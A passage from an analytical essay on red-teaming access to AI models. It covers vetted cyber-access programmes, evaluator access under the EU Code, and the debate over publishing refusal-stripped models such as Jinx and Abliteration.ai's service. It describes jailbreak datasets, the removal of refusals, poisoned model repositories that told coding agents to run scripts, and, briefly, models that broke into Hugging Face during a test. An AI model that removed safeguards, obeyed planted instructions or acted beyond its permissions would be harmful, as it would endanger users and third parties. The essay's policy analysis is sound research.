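So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves what to share. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, by contrast, requires its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The Code accepts three standards for what counts as appropriate: current best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. It does not define what each requires in practice. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards.

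According to Charnock and colleagues, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the chains of thought. However, that measure covers monitoring after a model has gone on the market. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same versions for full risk assessments before release, because the costs and security risks would be similar. This inference is sensible, but they concede that people can interpret the Code differently.

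The Code's provision on time is firmer. One appendix treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Another calls for evaluators to test how well safeguards withstand attack, which would be difficult without detailed information about those safeguards. An evaluator could use the Code to press for a helpful-only model before release, but has a stronger claim to one afterwards.

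### OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders

Companies have opened a third route for defenders of computer systems. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests from vetted users, and said it would extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers of access, Blue and Red.

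By late November, the tiers worked as follows, according to OpenAI's guide to the scheme:

| Models | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
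| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue is for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply. Red is for advanced security assessments, and OpenAI accepts applications for it only from businesses. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee access to either.

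According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, individual applicants need a paid plan, stricter account security and at least one physical security key (a device holding a login secret that nobody can copy) before starting identity verification. Anyone who later switches off the extra security can lose approval and must verify their identity again to regain it. Companies go through a separate review. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has pre-approved.

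*Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that users must also accept continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement. Even after approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them and, in many cases, the user turns them on for a particular request. This is useful because most of a security team's work doesn't need relaxed safeguards, and someone who stole a session would not automatically get reduced refusals.

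These models have "reduced refusals", but they are not helpful-only. When OpenAI offered trusted access to GPT-5.5, vetted defenders still could not use it for credential theft, malware deployment or breaking into other people's systems, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Under Daybreak, the model can decline a request, and separate filters can block or reroute it. The scheme also covers only cybersecurity, so it does not help someone who wants harmful examples to train a classifier on, or a judge that applies a different safety policy. Such trusted access serves people who protect software, but only a few of the people who red-team AI models.

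Restricted models can also help people without access to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and reported it to Google, which fixed it. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA. A patch protects every user of the browser, and attackers don't get the model that found the flaw. These projects are some of the best evidence for restricted access, but OpenAI ran both itself, so they don't show how much outside defenders have achieved.

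### One Anthropic model under two sets of safeguards

Ticong reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected US organisations. Mythos allows sensitive cybersecurity and biology research that Fable blocks.

An account by Anthropic of the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 explains what the general public cannot do with it. Classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

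- **Prohibited uses** include ransomware, malware development and sabotage of physical infrastructure. The classifiers should block all of these. Some have defensive uses, but Anthropic judges that they help attackers far more.
- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Fable 5 should block these as well.
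- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses** include secure programming, fixing known flaws and analysing existing malware. Any blocks here are probably mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it would rather allow, a practice it calls a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to catch more harmful requests.

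The case for vetting is clearest in the high-risk category. Penetration testers do much the same things as criminals, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that processes only the request cannot reliably identify either, so without vetting, a company has to either refuse professionals or help criminals. Anthropic therefore says it will block these uses in Fable until it has better controls to limit them to "known good actors".

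### Do developers choose their own examiners?

Critics of restricted access can point to Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic did not let AISI test the model beforehand, although similar US organisations did get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Bloomberg reported that the institute received no explanation.

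Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

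It is unclear whether the Mythos 5.1 decision has the same explanation. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, but at about the same time AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI had also been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic restricted that model to selected US organisations after a government review. Anthropic had another possible reason for caution, since it had just paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident with Mythos 5.

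The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would be able to test the latest models again. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he replied that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

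The criticism is largely correct and applies to defenders too, except that the developer's government may also choose who gets access. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind. According to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the government later took over deciding who could join OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted programmes. The White House describes participation as voluntary.

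Supporters of restricted access can reply that publishing uncensored models would not have solved AISI's problem. The institute wanted to examine Mythos 5.1, and it could have learned very little about that model from a stripped version of another one. Publishing Mythos 5.1's weights would have given AISI access, but it would have given every attacker access too. The better remedy is to give evaluators a right of access that neither a company nor a foreign government can easily withdraw. The EU Code is a step in that direction, though only for companies that sign it. Without such a right, evaluators can lose access before a model's launch, when they still have a chance to get its safeguards changed ahead of release.

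### Academics and small organisations

Vetting favours applicants who look like established companies. An independent researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red, and Blue is not available in every country. Mythos 5.1 is closed to organisations outside the United States. If someone fails OpenAI's verification, support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. A large company can ask its account manager for help, but a doctoral student probably doesn't have one.

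Wider schemes have eased this somewhat. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's models into their own products, so smaller customers can benefit without direct access to them. But this mainly helps people who want protection. Researchers can't use a finished security product to study how the model behaves when it doesn't refuse.

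Academics can also work with models that are already public. Many of the experiments on attacker models described earlier used small open-weight models, which researchers could strip or retrain without anyone's approval. This reply is partly fair, but it depends on the openness that restricted access is supposed to replace. It also leaves academics studying weaker models, when the most serious questions concern the strongest ones. It would be more consistent for laboratories to reserve places for universities and non-profits and let an outside party help choose who gets them. Some security researchers also say that the limits on Blue already leave defenders worse off than attackers who use stripped open-weight models.

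### When vetted access leaks

A vetting scheme can approve someone who should not have access, and even people it was right to approve can later misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. They also worry that someone could steal an evaluator's notes on getting around a company's classifiers and use them as a guide for attacks. With deeper access, evaluators might work out details of the model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, or in extreme cases recover part of its weights.

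Anthropic announced Mythos in spring 2026 as a model too dangerous for public release and shared it only with approved partners through Project Glasswing. The Verge Today reported that at least a few unauthorised parties got access anyway, but this is weak evidence for a serious claim because the site appears to be an unofficial copy of the news site The Verge. The report also doesn't establish what those parties did with the model. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in how it verified individuals for Daybreak Blue. After finding the fault, it removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to apply again.

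OpenAI's response shows why the type of leak matters. A company that discovers a mistake in its vetting can revoke access, even on a large scale. Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Anthropic withdrew both Mythos and Fable after a US export-control order. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 worldwide. Neither company could have revoked access if the weights had leaked. But revoking access also cuts off legitimate users, and a defender who had built her work around Fable would have lost it overnight.

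Closing an account doesn't undo what its owner has already done with it, such as writing a working exploit. Restricted access therefore depends on noticing misuse early, which depends on what the company can see. Business customers whose agreements stop OpenAI from keeping their data must set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also added closer monitoring to that model after its earlier models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. These measures should reduce the damage from a leaked account, but there is little public evidence on how quickly they detect misuse.

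### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Invited evaluators usually work under a contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement, mainly to protect the company, but clear rules also protect evaluators who follow them. Someone who tests a public model without an invitation may have no such protection. To show that a safeguard fails, she has to break it, which may violate the provider's terms and get her account closed.

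Computer security has a partial solution, the safe harbour, in which a company promises in advance not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules. AI companies have begun to borrow from that field. Anthropic, for example, opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways of getting past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Researchers who take part have legal protection from the programme only to the extent that its rules promise it.

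Anthropic has also drafted a scale for judging how serious a reported jailbreak is. The scale measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new receives the lowest grade, whatever its other scores. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score zero for how easily others could find it. By this scale, reporting a jailbreak privately reduces the danger, which is a good reason to protect the people who do it.

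Approval under a trusted-access scheme does not provide this protection either. OpenAI's terms allow Daybreak users to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and its policy counts work beyond that permission as abuse. This restriction is reasonable when the target is someone else's computer, but it is less suited to research on AI models, where the company that must give permission is often the one whose safeguards are being tested.

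## The case for public release

People who publish uncensored models think nobody should need a company's permission to work with a model that does not refuse requests, but their reasons differ. Eric Hartford, who removed the refusals from chatbots based on Llama, appealed mainly to users' freedom in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, also appeals mainly to users' freedom. Zhao and Dong released their Jinx models for safety researchers. The company Abliteration.ai says it serves defenders, and makes its money by selling them access.

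### Research outside the laboratories

Zhao and Dong begin by complaining that outside researchers can't get the helpful-only models that AI companies use in their own safety research, for instance to study models that only appear to share their developers' aims. Outsiders can therefore read the results but can't repeat the experiments.

A stripped Qwen model doesn't fully solve this problem, because outsiders can't use it to check what Anthropic reported about Claude. They need a version of Claude for that, which Anthropic could provide remotely. But much safety research concerns mechanisms that many models share. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in open-weight models, so other groups could check and qualify the finding without needing permission. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model before a second group has tested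 it. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* quotes Rambhatla, a researcher who helped find those weaknesses and still considers open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability".

This is a better argument for open weights than for publishing stripped copies of them. A competent research group can cheaply strip an open-weight model itself. The main benefit of a public copy is that everyone can use the same reference model, whereas groups that make their own may get models that behave differently. That benefit is modest, and a download limited to researchers would provide most of it.

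### Tools for small defenders

Devon, a co-founder of Abliteration.ai, argues that defenders have to reproduce what bad actors do and should be able to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The argument is strongest for people the laboratories' schemes leave out, such as independent penetration testers outside the United States. Police may also use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks, according to WXXI News.

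Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks free distribution creates obvious risks but agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). According to SC Media, some security firms told TechCrunch that they find such models valuable for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

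A security firm can fine-tune a model to suit its own work without anyone having to publish a model that answers everything. However, fine-tuning takes data, hardware and staff that a small firm may lack. Such a firm could download a public model instead, but so could a small criminal gang. Equal access for small firms is a good reason to widen the vetted schemes, but it justifies unrestricted release only if defenders gain more from these models than attackers do.

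### Users who set their own limits

Hartford accepts that refusals are good for general purposes, since they stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb. But he objects to a single American company choosing them for everyone, and thinks every political, religious and interest group should be able to have its own model. He also points out that refusals obstruct lawful work, such as writing a novel with murderous characters, and believes that software on his own computer should do what he asks.

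Weidmann similarly told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that "this very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He sees a model as a system for retrieving and processing information, like a search engine. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he says that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine".

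People can reasonably claim the right to set limits for themselves, but the victims of malware and fraud never agreed to those limits. Weidmann replies that criminals use models just as they use other tools. This is true, but whether a tool should be available to everyone depends on how much harm it makes possible. Most countries, for example, let anyone buy a hammer but restrict the sale of explosives.

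Hartford also makes an engineering argument, which he calls composability. He argues that a developer who wants to choose a model's limits should start with a model that has none and add them. A hospital and a games studio could then put different filters on the same model. This argument has some support from Ko and colleagues, who found that a safety-trained judge tends to apply its own policy instead of the one it is given.

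But composability only helps developers who want limits, since anyone who can choose whether to add a filter can also leave it out. Andrew Arditi, whose research established the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" and would like a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with almost every restriction removed. This would address much of Hartford's complaint, because a novelist needs violent scenes but not instructions for making nerve gas.

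### Data that should stay in-house

A security team may have to analyse stolen passwords, customer records or live malware, and may not be allowed to send them to an AI company. Running a model on its own machines avoids this problem. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with an open-weight model and advised others to have one ready, partly to keep credentials from leaving their systems, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that a company can also retrain such a model quickly for its own needs (ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*).

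Privacy is probably the most practical argument for public release, but it requires only open weights. A team needs an uncensored model only if the ordinary one refuses the work.

Downloading a stranger's stripped model can also expose the data that the team wanted to protect. In November 2026, the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models that carried malware. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two contained a hidden program for taking remote control of a Windows computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. Five is a tiny share of the uncensored models on the site. A team can avoid the danger by getting the original weights from their developer and removing the refusals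 itself, but a team that can do this doesn't need anyone to publish a stripped copy.

### What attackers already have

Supporters of release also say that criminals already have these models, so releasing another does little additional harm. According to The Insider, Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026.

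Woodward replies that although a determined criminal could remove the safeguards anyway, offering the stripped model to everyone is different. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, adds that nobody can control a model after its release and thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that if people can probably remove the guardrails of any open-weight model, the irreversible decision is the release of the original. This partly supports publishing a stripped copy, but it strengthens the case against releasing very capable weights in the first place.

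Even if attackers gain nothing new from a release, which is disputed, that would show only that the release does little harm. Supporters of the release would still need one of the other arguments to show that it does any good.

### Jinx

In August 2025, Zhao and Dong released Jinx, a set of ten models stripped of refusals. They were made from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and eight sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Zhao and Dong call Jinx the first helpful-only variant of open-weight models, although Hartford had published such models two years earlier.

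They tested each model before and after the change. The table gives their results for four of the Qwen3 models, with the original score first. The science questions are at graduate level.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Instructions followed | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 96% → 0% | 74.6% → 76.0% | 76.5% → 71.8% | 94.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 0% | 70.9% → 70.0% | 66.9% → 62.6% | 87.1% → 80.1% |
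| Qwen3-14B | 86% → 0% | 73.2% → 69.9% | 60.3% → 59.1% | 81.6% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 0% | 71.1% → 68.6% | 57.6% → 51.5% | 75.0% → 63.3% |

Zhao and Dong describe the loss of ability as minor. That is fair for the 14-billion-parameter model but generous for the 8-billion-parameter one, which lost almost 12 points in mathematics. That test has only 64 problems, so chance may explain part of the drop. A language model judged which answers were refusals. Its verdicts show that Jinx almost always complies, but they don't measure whether Jinx's harmful answers would work.

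Jinx models are mainly intended as a reference for spotting alignment failures. A researcher gives the same harmful request to a safety-trained model and to Jinx. If the two answers are similar, the safety training has probably failed on that request. This could help when an answer sounds evasive but still gives the harmful information. It adds little in obvious cases, because an ordinary judge model can already recognise compliance. The method also assumes that Jinx differs from the original model only in its refusals, which is doubtful because Jinx models have also given misaligned answers.

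Zhao and Dong suggest three other uses for Jinx. It could write harmful examples for training safeguard classifiers, give interpretability researchers a model without refusals to compare with the original, and play an uncooperative agent in simulations with several models. Laboratories have used their own helpful-only models for the first purpose.

The terms of release forbid using Jinx in commercial products or offering it to end users, and require research to follow the law and ethical standards. Zhao and Dong have no practical way to enforce these terms against someone who runs a downloaded copy in private. They call their method "a relatively simple recipe" but do not describe it in the paper's main text. Outside researchers can therefore use the models but can't easily check how the method changed them, which is awkward for a project meant to make safety research reproducible.

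Zhao and Dong defend the release by calling Jinx a "laboratory toy" and arguing that open-weight models were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks. Whatever its merits in August 2025, this defence does not apply to newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, as Stokel-Walker reports. Zhao and Dong had promised to keep updating Jinx as more advanced open-weight models appeared, but they would need a new justification for each of those releases.

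### Attack datasets and testing tools

Researchers who study attacks can also publish the attacks themselves, or the software that makes them. An early example is *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), which collected 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics from public logs of chatbot conversations and grouped them into about 5,700 distinct kinds. It then used ordinary released models, including Mixtral and GPT-4, to disguise harmful requests by combining several tactics at a time.

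The team released its code, models and WildJailbreak, a training dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. They did so because public safety data contained few disguised attacks, and models trained on open data were much worse at resisting them than models whose developers had private data. The dataset also includes harmless prompts that look like attacks, so that a model trained on it would learn to tell the two apart.

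To test the dataset, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions plus different kinds of safety data:

| Safety data added | HarmBench attack success | Success of the team's own disguised attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All of WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

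The team's own attacks are a favourable test because the team made them the same way as the training data. On a separate collection of well-known jailbreaks, the success rate fell only from 27.3% to 14.0%. This is still better evidence of a public benefit than there is for Jinx. A developer with no private safety data could download WildJailbreak and make a model safer without making it refuse much more often.

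Attackers can also read the dataset, but its tactics came from users who had already tried them, and developers can train against whatever it contains. The project also didn't need an uncensored model to write its attacks, which is consistent with the later finding that safety-trained models can do much of this work.

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues published their safety gap software so that others could estimate the risk of new open-weight models, but they withheld answers to their harmful questions. The University of Waterloo team also published TamperBench, a tool that simulates attacks on the safeguards of open-weight models, hoping that other researchers would improve it.

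Both groups released the means of testing instead of a model with its safeguards already removed. The difference is useful but small, since anyone can use the safety gap software to make such a model. Withholding material gives the most protection when the material is hard to produce, as with expert answers to questions about weapons.

### Selling access: Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, has built a business on the argument about defenders. In late August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which it advertised for offensive security, red teaming and testing AI agents (Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). In October it added a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, for "product owners and defenders". That same week, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the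 programming language behind most websites (Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company also markets to content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. One of its products generates training data that other models refuse to write. The example shown is 10,000 customer-service conversations about refunds, which any chatbot would write. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company says demand is strong for testing the AI agents of banks and other large firms. A tester can use the stripped model to check, for instance, whether someone could trick a bank's agent into making an unauthorised payment.

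Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports benchmark results from a startup that sells "unguarded" AI models. The startup's model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and completed 105 tasks on another, ExploitGym, in two hours. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 still led on some of the tests. These results suggest the model would be useful to a security team, but they are the startup's own, and it has an interest in reporting high scores.

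Abliteration.ai doesn't let customers download its modified weights, so it could check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off. The publishers of Jinx gave up this power, but Abliteration.ai uses little of it. Fame Systems reports that the company does not require standard identity checks, which it considers a poor way to separate legitimate users from abusive ones, and warns that barriers to access could exclude smaller providers. The company is right that identity checks don't reveal what someone intends to do, but they deter people who don't want to be traced and help investigators after an attack.

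The company's data policy, *Zero Retention*, makes investigation even harder. By default, Abliteration.ai stores no prompts or answers, only billing details, times, error codes and the amount of text processed. This protects a security firm's clients. However, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, a page for security customers, requires them to have written authorisation from the owner of any system they test, and says the company investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. The company probably can't investigate much without a record of what the customer asked.

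A company spokesperson told Wright that the models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. SC Media reports that the company is also working on ways to prevent violence. But when TechCrunch tested the service, it agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in the Chrome browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright. A penetration tester might need the password-stealing code, but help with pathogens has no obvious place in a service for defending computer systems, and the company could block it without losing the customers it says it wants.

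Customers can add their own limits through a separate product called Policy Gateway, which allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request according to the customer's rules. This is a commercial version of Hartford's composability. It lets a bank control what its employees do with the model, but it doesn't stop a customer who intends harm, because that customer writes the rules.

Pixel Magazine points out that hosting a model removes a practical obstacle for people who want to misuse it, since they, like other customers, don't have to download a huge model or manage the expensive hardware to run it. Other stripped versions of GLM-5.3 were already public, but few people can run a model of that size at home. A company that sells access also loses revenue from every customer it turns away. This doesn't make its argument about defenders wrong, but defenders' needs alone don't easily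 explain why it refuses to verify them.

### The comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Computer security has long had public tools that help both attackers and defenders. Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003, is a free collection of working exploits and the software to run them. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Penetration testers use both routinely, and many learn their trade on Metasploit. Supporters of uncensored models can fairly say that the profession decided defenders were better off having such tools than leaving them to criminals.

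Criminals make heavy use of security-testing tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. The security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware or similar tools in 2020, and linked about a quarter of them to these two products, though some of those may have belonged to legitimate testers. Legitimate use is harder to count because most of it happens inside clients' networks. The history therefore shows that many defenders value these tools, but not that the tools have prevented more break-ins than they have enabled.

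The comparison between stripped models and Metasploit is weakest on whether the underlying problem can be fixed. A Metasploit exploit usually targets a known flaw in a particular program, which the software's maker can fix, and a defender can run the same exploit to check that the fix worked. A stripped model can help with fraud, harassment or a biological weapon, and no software update protects people from those.

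A stripped model is also harder to control after release than Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. Fortra and Microsoft obtained a US court order against these copies in 2023. In a 2024 police operation, internet providers took down 593 of the 690 addresses that investigators had flagged. Fortra later said that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Investigators could find the pirated copies because Cobalt Strike communicates with a control server over the internet, whereas a stripped model can run on someone's laptop without contacting anything.

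Abliteration.ai's service is more like Cobalt Strike than Metasploit, because it and Cobalt Strike are both commercial products whose owners can choose their customers. The comparison is unfavourable to Abliteration.ai, because Fortra screens buyers of Cobalt Strike even though that tool has a much narrower range of uses.

Hugging Face's rules almost reverse the usual practice in computer security, where a tool made for breaking into systems is acceptable if professionals need it. Its content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but allows a model that answers everything if it wasn't designed for attacks. In early October 2026, the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reports that another version by the same creator, also with its refusals removed, stayed on the site, although users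 had to accept conditions before downloading it. Judging models by their advertised purpose gives creators a reason to advertise them differently.

Of the releases described here, WildJailbreak is most like Metasploit, because it collects known attacks that defenders can use to test and repair their models. Publishing a stripped model lets defenders produce new attacks, but they have to work out the fixes themselves.

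## The case against public release

Some opponents of publishing stripped models support open weights. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI, but he objects to releasing highly capable models whose refusals anyone can remove. In July 2026 he argued that a model's capability limits how much it could help a terrorist, while its willingness determines how much help it gives. Developers will keep raising capability because that is what makes a model worth building, so willingness is what they can realistically control. Stripping a model gives up that control. In a pilot test by Hadley's organisation, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

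Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates the dangers of AI, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm, SC Media reports. The comparison is fair in that these models lack restraint, but the user still has to supply the harmful aim.

On 22 April 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, showed members of the US House of Representatives AI models with their refusals removed. The members questioned several American and foreign models. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes one comparison, in which users asked for a plan to attack that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. A model with its refusals intact declined, and an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.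 Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said he had an answer in under three seconds. NCITE held another demonstration on Capitol Hill shortly before the anniversary of the September 11 attacks (NCITE, 2026).

The demonstrations are good evidence that stripped models comply quickly, but much weaker evidence of danger, because Nickel mentions no check on whether any of the plans would have worked. One congressman was struck that the models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but the main obstacle to making one is getting the material.

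### A release cannot be recalled

Hadley and the ethics professor Catherine Flick both object that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable.

Deleting the public copy of a model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, which they can upload elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. Users would probably re-upload deleted language models too. According to WXXI News, Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, is already working to keep the tool available in case hosting sites take down abliterated models.

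An invented example shows why the power to withdraw a model is worth something even when the model will probably do no harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is harmless. In that case it brings benefits of 10 units a year if published, or 8 if a company hosts it for vetted users only. There is a 10% chance that it turns out harmful and adds damage of h units a year. The company would notice and withdraw it after one year, but a published model would go on doing damage. The expected values over five years are:

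public release = 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 5h = 45 − 0.5h

hosted release = 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × h = 36 − 0.1h

If h is 50, hosting is worth 31 and publishing 20. If h is 5, hosting is worth 35.5 and publishing 42.5. The two are equal when h is 22.5.

Supporters of release can accept this reasoning and argue that h is small, because similar stripped models already exist. Hadley is more concerned with the original weights. His main proposal is that developers try removing their own model's refusals before releasing its weights, and publish the results. If the refusals come off and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release or no release may be the right response. He knew of no major open-weight developer that had published such a test.

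### Nobody can monitor local use

Sceptics about AI and terrorism point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees, but thinks this makes stripped models more worrying, because one running on private hardware closely fits that description. There is also no provider to record requests, notice a pattern in them or close the user's account.

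This is persuasive for small models, but the most capable open-weight models are not cheap or simple to run. Hadley accepts that an individual could not run one with 2.8 trillion parameters at home. He calls that a logistics problem, which disappears as soon as somebody hosts a stripped version for anyone with an account. He expected such a service to come from a country with permissive laws, but Abliteration.ai launched its stripped GLM-5.3 in California a few weeks later.

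Running a model locally keeps conversations private, which can hide a terrorist but also protects a hospital or a security team with confidential data. Monitoring doesn't always prevent violence either. Nickel reports that the man suspected of a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, a hosted service with safeguards. But Florida's attorney general could still open an investigation into OpenAI. If the suspect had used a local model, there would have been no company to question and perhaps no record outside his computer.

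Without monitoring, the argument is also hard to settle with data. Developers and researchers cannot count the attacks people plan with local models or the vulnerabilities defenders find with them. Evidence about use comes mostly from forum posts, court cases and what users choose to reveal. Both a lack of recorded attacks and a few alarming anecdotes are therefore weak evidence about how safe stripped models are and how often people misuse them.

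### Removing refusals helps the unskilled most

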